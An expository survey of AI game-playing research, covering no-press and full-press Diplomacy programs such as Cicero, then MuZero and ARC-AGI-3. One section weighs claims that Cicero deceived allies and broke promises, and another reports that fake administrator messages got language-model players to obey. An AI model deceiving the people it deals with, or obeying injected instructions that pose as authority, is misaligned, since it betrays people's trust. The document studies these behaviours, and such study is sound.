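Diplomacy involves both cooperation and conflict. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces. Each starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

Each turn, all players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or help carry an army across water. Units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. If a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich without support, the attack fails. If a Russian army in Silesia supports that exact move, two units face one and the Germans must retreat. If the Russian army instead supports a move from Tyrolia to Munich, its support doesn't help the French army, and the French attack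 fails.

Each unit has an average of 26 possible orders, so a player often has more than $10^{20}$ combinations to choose from. Because the orders are simultaneous, good players also need to be somewhat unpredictable.

If nobody wins, a common scoring system gives player $i$

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player controls. Suppose three players remain, with 14, 10 and 10 centres. They score 49%, 25% and 25%. If the two smaller powers cooperate and each take two centres from the leader, they rise to 37% each and the leader falls to 26%. The scores always add up to 100%, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so their interests partly overlap.

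In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns. No-press Diplomacy forbids messages, so players can show their intentions only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

### A self-taught player among strangers

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program trained without human games. On each turn, one network proposes promising sets of orders for every player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium for that single turn. To find moves the first network overlooked, it also changes a few neighbouring units' orders at a time and keeps the changes that help.

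The team first tried a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, on the full map. Their program, DORA, scored 78% against top players after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it first. So the enormous number of possible orders doesn't prevent superhuman play. Like KataGo, DORA could still be exploited, and a program trained only to beat it won about 90% of their games.

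The results were different in the seven-player version. In the table below, one program plays against six copies of another, and equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
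| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play that began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than average among human-like players, but SearchBot, a human-like player, did terribly among DORAs. If DORA were just weak, SearchBot should have done well against it. Even two DORAs from separate runs couldn't cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the programs had probably reached different equilibria, with different conventions about who supports whom. Training that started from human games led to an equilibrium that worked much better with human-like players.

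### Planning while staying close to human play

A program can fit in with human players by imitating them, but it also copies their mistakes and tends to play worse than they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, which plans for a high score while penalising departures from human play, and also extended it to Hanabi.

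The method starts with an anchor policy $\tau_i$, a network that predicts what a human would do in player $i$'s position. Each player then tries to maximise

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's own policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, and $u_i$ is the expected score. The last part, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\|\tau_i)=\sum_a\pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$, measures how far the policy has moved from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The program repeatedly adjusts all the players' policies in response to each other. If the average value $Q(a)$ of each action settles down, the policy approaches

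$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Ataraxos's search uses nearly the same rule, but stays close to its own network instead of to people.

Suppose a player has three options, with these human probabilities and expected scores.

| Option | Human probability | Expected score | Policy at $\lambda=0.1$ | At $\lambda=0.01$ | At $\lambda=0.0001$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support a neighbour | 80% | 0.20 | 76% | 29% | 0% |
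| Attack the neighbour | 19% | 0.22 | 22% | 51% | 0% |
| Make an odd-looking move | 1% | 0.24 | 1% | 20% | 100% |

A high $\lambda$ gives a slightly improved human, and a very low one gives a player who always takes the highest score.

Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses both. While planning, it draws each player's $\lambda$ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which models the players as a mixture of conventional and more calculating ones. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with $\lambda=0.0001$. It can therefore make an odd-looking move, but only if the move scores well when the others act roughly like people.

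The anchor policy came from about 46,000 online games. The team then trained Diplodocus by self-play, much as it had trained DORA, but used this planning method instead of the ordinary equilibrium calculation. During training, programs without an anchor got worse at predicting human moves. The more strongly anchored version of Diplodocus kept its accuracy while its scores against human-like programs rose.

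### The tournament with people

The team tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low differed in how strongly training had tied them to human play. BRBot had learned to score as high as possible against programs that only imitated people. The ranks below account for the strength of the opposition and the starting country, and cover the 43 participants with at least five games.

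| Player | Rank | Games | Average score (± standard error) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 50 | 27% ± 4 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 13 | 25% ± 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 50 | 26% ± 4 |
| A human who played often | 5 | 57 | 22% ± 3 |
| BRBot | 6 | 50 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 50 | 13% ± 3 |

Diplodocus-High led the highest-ranked human by two percentage points, with a standard error of about seven. Even if it really were five points better than some expert, each would need to play around 250 games for that lead to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The assumption of opposed interests therefore counts as only partly dropped.

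The anonymous format also made the game easier in one respect. Diplomacy players normally learn whom to trust from past behaviour, and may gang up on a known program, but anonymity prevented both.

Three expert players then reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like as an ally. They disagreed about which version, and one expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak. Another complained that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had turned it down. DORA's faults were more basic, such as starting fights it couldn't win without help and failing to account for retaliation.

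### DipLLM

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy. The model writes one unit's order at a time, taking into account the orders it has already written. With ten units, it makes ten choices among about 26 options each, instead of one choice among $1.4\times10^{14}$ combinations. The training examples came from games played by DipNet, an older imitation program, with piKL used to estimate how good each order was.

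Splitting up the decision was essential. Against six copies of DipNet, a language model trained to write all its orders at once scored 0.8%, while DipLLM scored 29.4%. In a mixed group of programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, while Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy with messages, averaged 20.8%. Neither program searched during these games. DipLLM also won more than its equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that did search.

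Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero to play strongly, though it relied on games and value estimates from other programs. They didn't test it against people or Diplodocus, so they haven't shown that it is superhuman.

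## Negotiating in words: Cicero and later language models

Diplodocus and DipLLM played Diplomacy without exchanging messages. In the ordinary game, called full-press Diplomacy, much of the skill lies in the players' private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's Cicero, the first program to play the full game at a human level. Cicero scored well above average in an online league. Neither Cicero nor any later program has beaten the game's best players in a published test large enough to rule out luck.

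### What messages add

Talk is worthless in chess or two-player poker because if one player gains by making the other believe something, the other loses by believing it. In Diplomacy, France and Russia can both gain by attacking Germany together, so Russia has some reason to listen to France.

Messages make the number of possible moves practically unlimited. Even without messages, a player may have $10^{20}$ combinations of orders, but a program can tell which ones are legal. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ ten-word strings, and no rule separates the useful ones from the rest.

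Nothing enforces a promise, either. Because orders are simultaneous, Russia finds out whether France kept its word only when it is too late to respond. Conversations are also private, so France can offer the same province to two neighbours.

The hardest problem for a self-taught program is getting practice at negotiating. It can use the rules to work out the result of any set of orders, but no simulator can predict how a person will answer an offer or a threat. Self-play can't provide this practice, since it wouldn't even teach the program English. Records of human conversations are the obvious substitute, though they can't show what would have happened after a different message.

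### How Cicero works

The website webDiplomacy gave the team records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included messages, 12.9 million in total. The team took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had been trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each message given the board, recent orders, and the sender's conversations and rating. During play, Cicero always gave the model the highest rating band so that the model would imitate better players.

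A model trained only this way can write a plausible message that is unrelated to the program's next moves. The team therefore trained it to write messages that fit a given plan, meaning orders for both the sender and the recipient.

To do this, they needed to know the plan behind each human message. The orders players submitted were a poor guide, because the sender might have lied or changed their mind. The team trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. A turn looked dishonest if a player seemed likely to start the next one by complaining about a lie. To label a message, they cut off the conversation after it, added invented replies in which both players confirmed their orders, and had the model predict those orders. The predictions matched hand-written labels in 97% of cases in a small test, compared with 77% for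 a simpler method.

During a game, Cicero repeats four steps.

1. It predicts what each player will do, using a model that has learned from human games and takes both the board and Cicero's conversations into account.
2. It adjusts these predictions with piKL, the planning method that Diplodocus also used, and chooses its own orders. Because conversations are private, it works out its predictions for each player separately, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player.
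3. It chooses orders to suggest to the player it is writing to. Among those the player might plausibly give, it picks the ones that would help Cicero most. The language model then drafts messages that fit both players' orders.
4. It filters out bad drafts and sends one that remains.

Cicero updates its plan as messages come and go, and at the end of the turn it submits the latest version. In choosing its own orders, it looks for the action $a_i$ that maximises

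$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\log\tau_i(a_i),\qquad \lambda=0.003.$$

Here $u_i$ is Cicero's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the others play as predicted, and $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the probability that a person in Cicero's position would give the orders $a_i$ after the same conversations. Orders that are ten times as probable get a bonus of $0.003\times\ln 10\approx0.007$, or 0.7 percentage points of the final score. This favours orders that fit what Cicero has been discussing, but a slightly larger gain in expected score outweighs it.

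The expected scores came from self-play without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken far too much computation, so Cicero never practised negotiating. The team kept the self-play close to the combinations of orders people give in real games, which partly reflect the players' private agreements.

Planning made Cicero much stronger than imitation alone. In simulated games, it averaged 32.0% against six programs that only imitated people, while one imitator against six copies of Cicero averaged 4.5%.

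Planning also made Cicero harder to fool. In one position, an imitation program playing England had a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the chance that the program would send it there rose to 85%. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the program had learned to treat them as a sign of one. Planning reduces this weakness by accounting for how good each move would be for England.

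### Filtering the drafts

Even with a plan to follow, the language model made many mistakes. The team trained 16 classifiers to recognise nonsense, using real messages and damaged copies of them, for example with Paris changed to Picardy. In live games, these classifiers rejected 53% of the drafts they checked.

Another filter rejects a draft if it would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it rejected 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan and 24% of the others. The test contained only 20 contradictory messages, so the 65% is a rough estimate.

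A third filter compares eight drafts by predicting how the recipient would respond to each. If the choice seems to matter enough, the filter discards the three drafts with the worst expected results for Cicero. This helps prevent Cicero from telling an enemy where it is about to attack. Simpler filters remove insults, repeated messages and remarks about things Cicero has no information about, such as time zones.

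Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked whether Italy could move an army to Venice. It later objected to the move. When Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea, Cicero replied that all was well.

### One exchange through the system

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and has been fighting England. It proposes a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then show what Cicero does after three different replies.

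| England's reply | Cicero's reaction |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | Predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, pulls back its fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it can't trust France | Predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh |
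| Agrees, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast |

After the third reply, the prediction model takes England's offer into account, but the planner finds that leaving Kiel and Holland would expose France too much. It therefore passes the language model a plan in which the fleet withdraws and the armies stay. If the language model still drafted a promise to leave Holland, the second filter should reject it, because the promise would make France's real orders seem less likely. A draft that revealed a French weakness might fail the third filter.

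Cicero uses the conversation and what England stands to gain to predict what England will do. It makes no separate judgement about whether England is lying.

### What it took to run

The team trained the message-writing model on 256 GPUs for 100,000 steps, and the model that labelled messages with plans on 128 GPUs for 250,000 steps. They report steps instead of hours and give no figure for the self-play, so the total compute is unknown.

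Playing also took a lot of computing power. To keep up with fast games, Cicero used one machine for each of its six conversations and another to update its orders. The team describes a machine with eight GPUs, so Cicero would have used 56 in total if all seven machines were alike. It took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. Ataraxos needed one GPU to play Stratego.

### Forty games in an online league

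Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league and sent 5,277 messages. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after eight game years. The 82 opponents were anonymous to one another and didn't know that one player was a program.

Cicero averaged 25.8%. Scores in each game add up to 100%, so its opponents averaged 12.4%. If scores varied as much from game to game as they did in Diplodocus's tournament, Cicero's average has a standard error of about 4.5 points and is roughly 2.6 standard errors above an equal share of 14.3%. Cicero was therefore very probably better than the average player it met.

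Its rank depends on how many games a player needs to be included.

| Minimum games | Players, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83 | 10th |
| 2 | 46 | 4th |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd |

The claim that Cicero ranked in the top 10% comes from the middle row. Six of the nine people above Cicero in the full list had played only one game. The only regular player above it averaged 35.0% over 11 games, a lead of about one standard error, so it is unclear which of the two was stronger.

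Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. Participants could play up to six games each and were ranked on their best three results. Only six of the 21 participants played at least five games, so most had fewer chances to get three good scores.

These results don't show that Cicero could beat the best players. It played whoever joined the league, including 37 people it faced only once, and the paper reports no match against leading experts. Cicero was also protected by secrecy, as Diplodocus had been by anonymity. No player expressed suspicion in a message during a game, though one wondered afterwards whether an account was a bot.

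The short negotiation rounds may have helped Cicero too. A round can last 24 to 72 hours in games by mail or online, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025). Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people overlooked some of Cicero's errors because everyone was in a hurry, and they expect longer games to be harder for it. Cicero plans its conversations around the current turn and doesn't consider how a message might affect a relationship years later in the game.

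### How much the messages helped

A program could do well in such a league through good tactics alone. To see what the messages added, Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the ones it would have given before any conversation that turn. They counted the times Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported unit made that move. Conversation raised this from 2.1 to 2.6 times per game. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

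In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) restricted Cicero's messages directly. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three wrote as usual. In another third, they could send only messages about game actions. In the rest, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

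The best kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The content of the messages therefore made little difference to the score in games among copies of Cicero.

Being left out of the conversation seems to lower Cicero's score more. In Bakhtin and colleagues' simulations, a version that neither sent messages nor considered them averaged 10.5% ± 1.0 against six ordinary copies, below the equal share of 14.3%. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns the content of messages rather than the loss of all communication. Neither result shows how much Cicero's messages influence people.

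Simulated opponents can be especially misleading about the value of messages. Against six programs that only imitated people, Cicero's score rose from 32.0% to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. Removing the filters that blocked its nonsensical messages didn't hurt its score. The imitators had learned that friendly players write often, so they acted friendly toward anyone who wrote often.

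### Playing people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people who, this time, knew they would face a program. Cicero won 20, partly because it held 99 of the 168 seats. Each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. With equally good players, Cicero would have won about 14 games. If each game were an independent draw with those odds, it would win 20 or more about 1% of the time.

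Comparing win rates by seat is fairer. Each copy of Cicero won about 20% of its games, while each human won at most 6%. The copies may also have worked well together because they shared habits, as copies of DORA did in the no-press game.

The paper concludes that Cicero's strategy is superhuman and reports that it won against top players. But the games were fast, with ten-minute turns, and the researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums instead of arranging a long series against the best. The result is good evidence that Cicero's tactics are strong, but it does not establish superhuman play by the standard used here.

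People also learned to recognise Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when players miss the program or mistake a person for it. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Even people who had never played against Cicero before reached 0.77.

### Lying and persuasion

To measure broken promises, the researchers used software that translated messages into the orders the sender had promised, then checked whether the sender gave those orders. To measure persuasion, they asked human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans directly from the program. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient followed it and hadn't already planned to.

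| Sender and recipient | Messages followed by a broken promise | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| A person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| One person to another | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| One copy of Cicero to another | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They also seem to have broken promises more often, but this result is less reliable because it depends on software that detected broken promises. When the software was checked, only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it missed almost 30% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect when a player betrayed a general promise of alliance.

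People still thought Cicero lied more often than other people did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, against 7.1% of each other's. They weren't good judges, since they identified only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. Distrust of programs may therefore explain some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion. People also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of those to each other.

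### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Cross (2026) writes in a news article, *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, that Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep and broke alliances when doing so was most useful. Bakhtin and colleagues, by contrast, describe its messages as "largely honest and helpful".

Meta's account fits the way Cicero writes about the current turn. Each message is based on the orders Cicero intends to give at that moment, and a filter checks for contradictions, though it misses some. But Cicero can change its plan after sending a message and doesn't have to tell the other player. Its statements about later turns come from a model of what people usually do, so a promise about next year isn't based on Cicero's own plan. Cicero can also hide an attack by leaving it out of its messages.

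Cicero can therefore break a promise that matched its plan at the time. To show that it never intended to keep a promise, a researcher would have to compare the message with Cicero's plan at that moment. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared promises with final orders, so their 0.76% figure doesn't separate deliberate lies from changed plans and mistakes. The figure doesn't support the idea that Cicero was unusually treacherous, but it doesn't show that all its promises were sincere.

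Cross also attributes the deception to optimisation. Cicero's self-play contained no messages, so it couldn't have rewarded lying. But two other parts of the design could have encouraged misleading messages. The language model learned from human players, some of whom lied, and the third filter favours drafts that lead the recipient to act in ways that help Cicero.

### General language models

Cicero needed years of human games and a purpose-built planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, presented at the AAAI conference, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tested whether general language models could play without either. Their software describes the board in text, including the nearest enemies and supply centres for each unit, and lists every legal order. It also keeps a private diary for each player. The models negotiate over several rounds and then write their orders.

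In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the models were given the legal ones. Testing one model cost between \$15 and \$250.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Small models often left their units where they were, which wastes a turn. When the researchers told Devstral-Small more and more forcefully to attack, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. A model's score in such a test may therefore reflect the prompt as much as its ability to negotiate.

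Friendly relations may even have held o3 back. It stayed on better terms with its neighbours than Kimi-K2 did, but the two scored nearly the same in full-press games. In games without messages, o3 did significantly better than Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's alliances made it reluctant to take territory from friends. The experiment doesn't establish this, since they didn't test whether the gap between the two models depended on the version of the game.

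The researchers also used GPT-4o to find promises and judge whether four of the models kept them. The models broke between 35% and 51% of the promises GPT-4o identified. They broke promises to support another unit or join an attack much more often than promises to stay neutral. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including those that contained no promise. Some broken promises may have been failed attempts to write a valid order. GPT-4o's judgements also agreed only moderately when the researchers repeated them at different settings.

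Language models had a weakness that human players don't share. In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy almost never worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and fake administrator messages ordering the recipient to obey worked 31% of the time. Mistral-Small was the only target, so other models might be harder to fool.

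### Talking like a person

Li and colleagues studied how people negotiate and whether language models do the same. In about 4,000 human games, they used a language model to label eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, apologising and building rapport. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

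Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers throughout the game, even when both had the same number of centres. This still doesn't prove the tactics caused the wins, because better players may talk more, and a player whose plans are going well has more to discuss.

The team then had three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters write replies at 1,000 points in human games. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on messages from players who had just gained centres made the models' style more human, but they played no complete games, so it is unknown whether this would help them win.

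### Full-press Diplomacy in December 2026

Nobody appears to have published a match between current language models and leading human players at the full game, including messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* first appeared in August 2025, so its models are well over a year old, and they played only other programs. Xu and colleagues showed that DipLLM could outscore Cicero, but only in games without messages.

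Superhuman play at full-press Diplomacy therefore remains unproven, and the assumption of opposed interests still counts as only partly dropped. Models have improved so much since Cicero that a current one might do far better, but confirming a five-point lead over an expert would take about 250 games. At the pace of Cicero's league, with six people in each game, that is about 2,700 hours of human play, and games with day-long negotiations would take far longer.

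## Playing without being told the rules

Cicero had to predict how people would answer its messages, but its developers had given it the rules of Diplomacy. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero without being given the rules to plan with. It still practised on the real games, far more than any person could. Language models now approach unfamiliar games more like people do. By December 2026 the best of them could work out simple puzzle games that nobody had explained to them, in about as few moves as an ordinary person needs.

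### What "known rules" can mean

The assumption that the rules are known combines four claims:

- The planner has the rules, so a program that looks ahead can compute exactly where each move leads.
- The trainer can run the game, so the program can practise on a working copy as much as it likes, even if it never sees the rules inside.
- The player has met this game before, in training or in earlier matches.
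- The rules stay fixed, so whatever the player has learned about them remains true.

All four hold for AlphaZero, but none holds for a newcomer to the card game Mao. The newcomer has no rulebook, no way to practise alone and no experience of the game, and in many versions the winner of each round adds another secret rule.

When people say a program learned without the rules, they usually mean only that its planner doesn't have them. This is less unusual than it sounds. The Generals.io agent, for example, doesn't plan, but someone had to write all the rules into the simulator it trained on.

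### Planning inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places, according to Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The rules supplied the position after each simulated move, the legal moves in that position, and the result if the game was over. MuZero replaces all of this with three learned functions:

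$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,v^k=f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns what the program has observed so far, such as the recent board positions, into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined move $a^k$ and returns the next hidden state and any reward for the move. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. MuZero then runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but it steps from one hidden state to the next and never uses the real game until it has chosen its move.

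The team trained all three functions together on games that MuZero had played against itself. Starting from a position in one of these games, they fed $g$ the next five moves that MuZero had actually made. After each move, they compared the network's predictions with the move probabilities from the search, the eventual result of the game and any reward. The training minimises

$$l_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[l^p(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+l^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

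The first two terms in the brackets are AlphaZero's penalties for wrong move probabilities and wrong values, now applied to the current position and five imagined steps. The last term penalises predicted rewards $r$ that differ from the real rewards $u$. It is unnecessary for the board games because they have no points along the way.

This formula doesn't require a hidden state to resemble a chessboard, and nobody could work out the rules of chess by looking at a hidden state. It only has to contain the information that affects the network's predictions. If it left out the capture of a queen, the network's value estimate for the position a few moves later would be badly wrong, and training would adjust the network toward including the capture.

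It picks up the other rules in the same indirect way. Illegal moves never occur in its training games, so it soon learns to give them almost no probability when it looks ahead. The search can continue past checkmate because the team trained the network to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

### How well MuZero played

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero despite using a smaller network, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move in these comparisons, which took about a tenth of a second. Errors in a learned model could build up during longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go by allowing up to 10 seconds per move, and MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules. MuZero did not play any human champions, so the evidence that it is superhuman depends on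 AlphaZero being superhuman.

The team also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where it saw only the screen and its own past actions. Researchers usually score these games on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, and it outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the testers weren't champions and in many of the games a player who survives can keep scoring almost indefinitely. MuZero also scored below the tester in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero and the tester scored 4,753. A player of that game must complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that learns from points has little to learn from until then.

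Looking ahead helped less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate learned model.

For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 16 to train the network. AlphaZero had used 5,000 to generate games, but those were older chips, and Schrittwieser and colleagues give the length of MuZero's training in steps instead of days, so these figures can't be used to compare total compute. Each simulation takes roughly the same amount of compute in both programs, though, so planning with a learned model doesn't seem to have needed much more compute than planning with the true rules. Training on an Atari game took only 40 TPUs and 12 hours.

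### What MuZero was still given

MuZero received a list of the legal moves in the current position before each search, which reveals quite a lot about a game. When a chess player is in check, for example, the list contains only moves that escape it, so MuZero never had to learn by trial and error that a player can't ignore a check.

It also received the rewards, which were the points in Atari and the results of finished board games. Its developers set up the inputs to suit each game. They described a chess move by its starting square, its destination and any promotion. In chess they gave the network the last 100 positions, rather than the eight it got in Go, so that it could predict draws correctly.

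MuZero could practise without limit on real copies of the games. It played about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or ten and a half years at normal speed. A second version learned more from each game by searching old positions again. It needed 200 million frames, or 39 days, and reached a median human-normalised score of 731%. By contrast, a person can usually tell what a new Atari game is about within a few minutes.

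The original MuZero assumed that each move has only one possible outcome. Stochastic MuZero, a later version that played 2048 and backgammon, dropped this assumption and still wasn't told the rules.

### Rules that arrive minutes before the match

In general game playing, a program receives the complete rules of a game shortly before the first move. Neither the program nor its developers have seen the game before, but its planner can use the rules to simulate play for as long as the preparation time allows. MuZero's situation is almost the reverse, since its planner isn't given the rules but it can train at length on a game its developers already know.

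Researchers at Stanford University started an annual competition in 2005. They wrote the rules in Game Description Language, a logical notation that specifies the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, when the game ends and what each player scores. A program can turn this description into a simulator without human help. It then has a few minutes to prepare, and usually less than a minute for each move.

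The earliest winners used the preparation time to build an evaluation function from the rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search. The method suited the competition because it can judge a position by playing random games from it, without anyone knowing in advance what a good position looks like. The programs competed against each other, so their record shows which methods work best with new rules, but not whether any of them could beat a strong human player at a new game.

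Someone still had to translate each game into formal logic, and the original language could describe only games without chance or hidden information. A 2010 extension added support for both. Language models have since made the translation much easier.

### Language models that write the rules as code

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a language model the rules in ordinary English and some records of play, and has it write a Python program that implements the game. Monte Carlo tree search then uses this program to choose moves. When language models pick moves directly, they often choose illegal ones and don't look far ahead. With the program, the search can list the legal moves and examine thousands of continuations, provided the model has written the rules correctly.

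*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) specifies that such a program must produce the position after any action, the legal actions, the player to move, the final payoffs, and what each player can see. The first four define chess, and the fifth handles hidden information. For games like poker, the program must also generate a complete history that fits everything one player has seen, for example by dealing the opponent a possible hand. The search can then use the program without further training.

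Having the correct rules helps less in poker than in chess, however. The rules determine which hands an opponent could have, but the probability of each hand depends on how the opponent plays. The same is true of the hidden pieces in Stratego.

Small mistakes in the code can also do more damage than their frequency suggests. Suppose a language model writes a chess program that counts stalemate as a win for the player who causes it, when it is a draw. Few recorded games end in stalemate, so the program might predict nearly every recorded move and result correctly. But a search using this program would steer toward stalemate when well ahead, because that would seem to be the easiest way to win, and it would draw games it could have won. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) distinguishes between how accurately a model predicts and whether it is adequate for play. Tests on positions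 the search steers toward would catch more of these errors than tests on recorded games.

### Games with no instructions

A language model can also write rules as code when it has to discover them first. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 computer games, also called ARC-AGI-3, that test this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what the goal is. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

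Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic rules through play, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, so a player has to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. The designers made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

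The games are otherwise easier than those in earlier sections, because they pause until the player acts and have no opponent.

To compare AI with people, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. It took the people who finished a given level, ranked them by how many actions they used, and made the middle one the baseline. If there were two in the middle, it chose the one who had used more actions. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the AI finishes the level in $a$ actions, the AI scores

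$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. With a baseline of 10 actions, finishing in 20 scores 25%, and finishing in 100 scores 1%. An AI gets a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

ARC-AGI-3's score counts only actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them. But it can't learn by playing millions of games. Even the version of MuZero designed to learn from less play made about 50 million decisions to learn one Atari game. In ARC-AGI-3, the foundation stops a run once it reaches five times the human baseline on a level, so if people need 50 actions, an AI gets 250. Finishing at that point would earn no more than 4% anyway.

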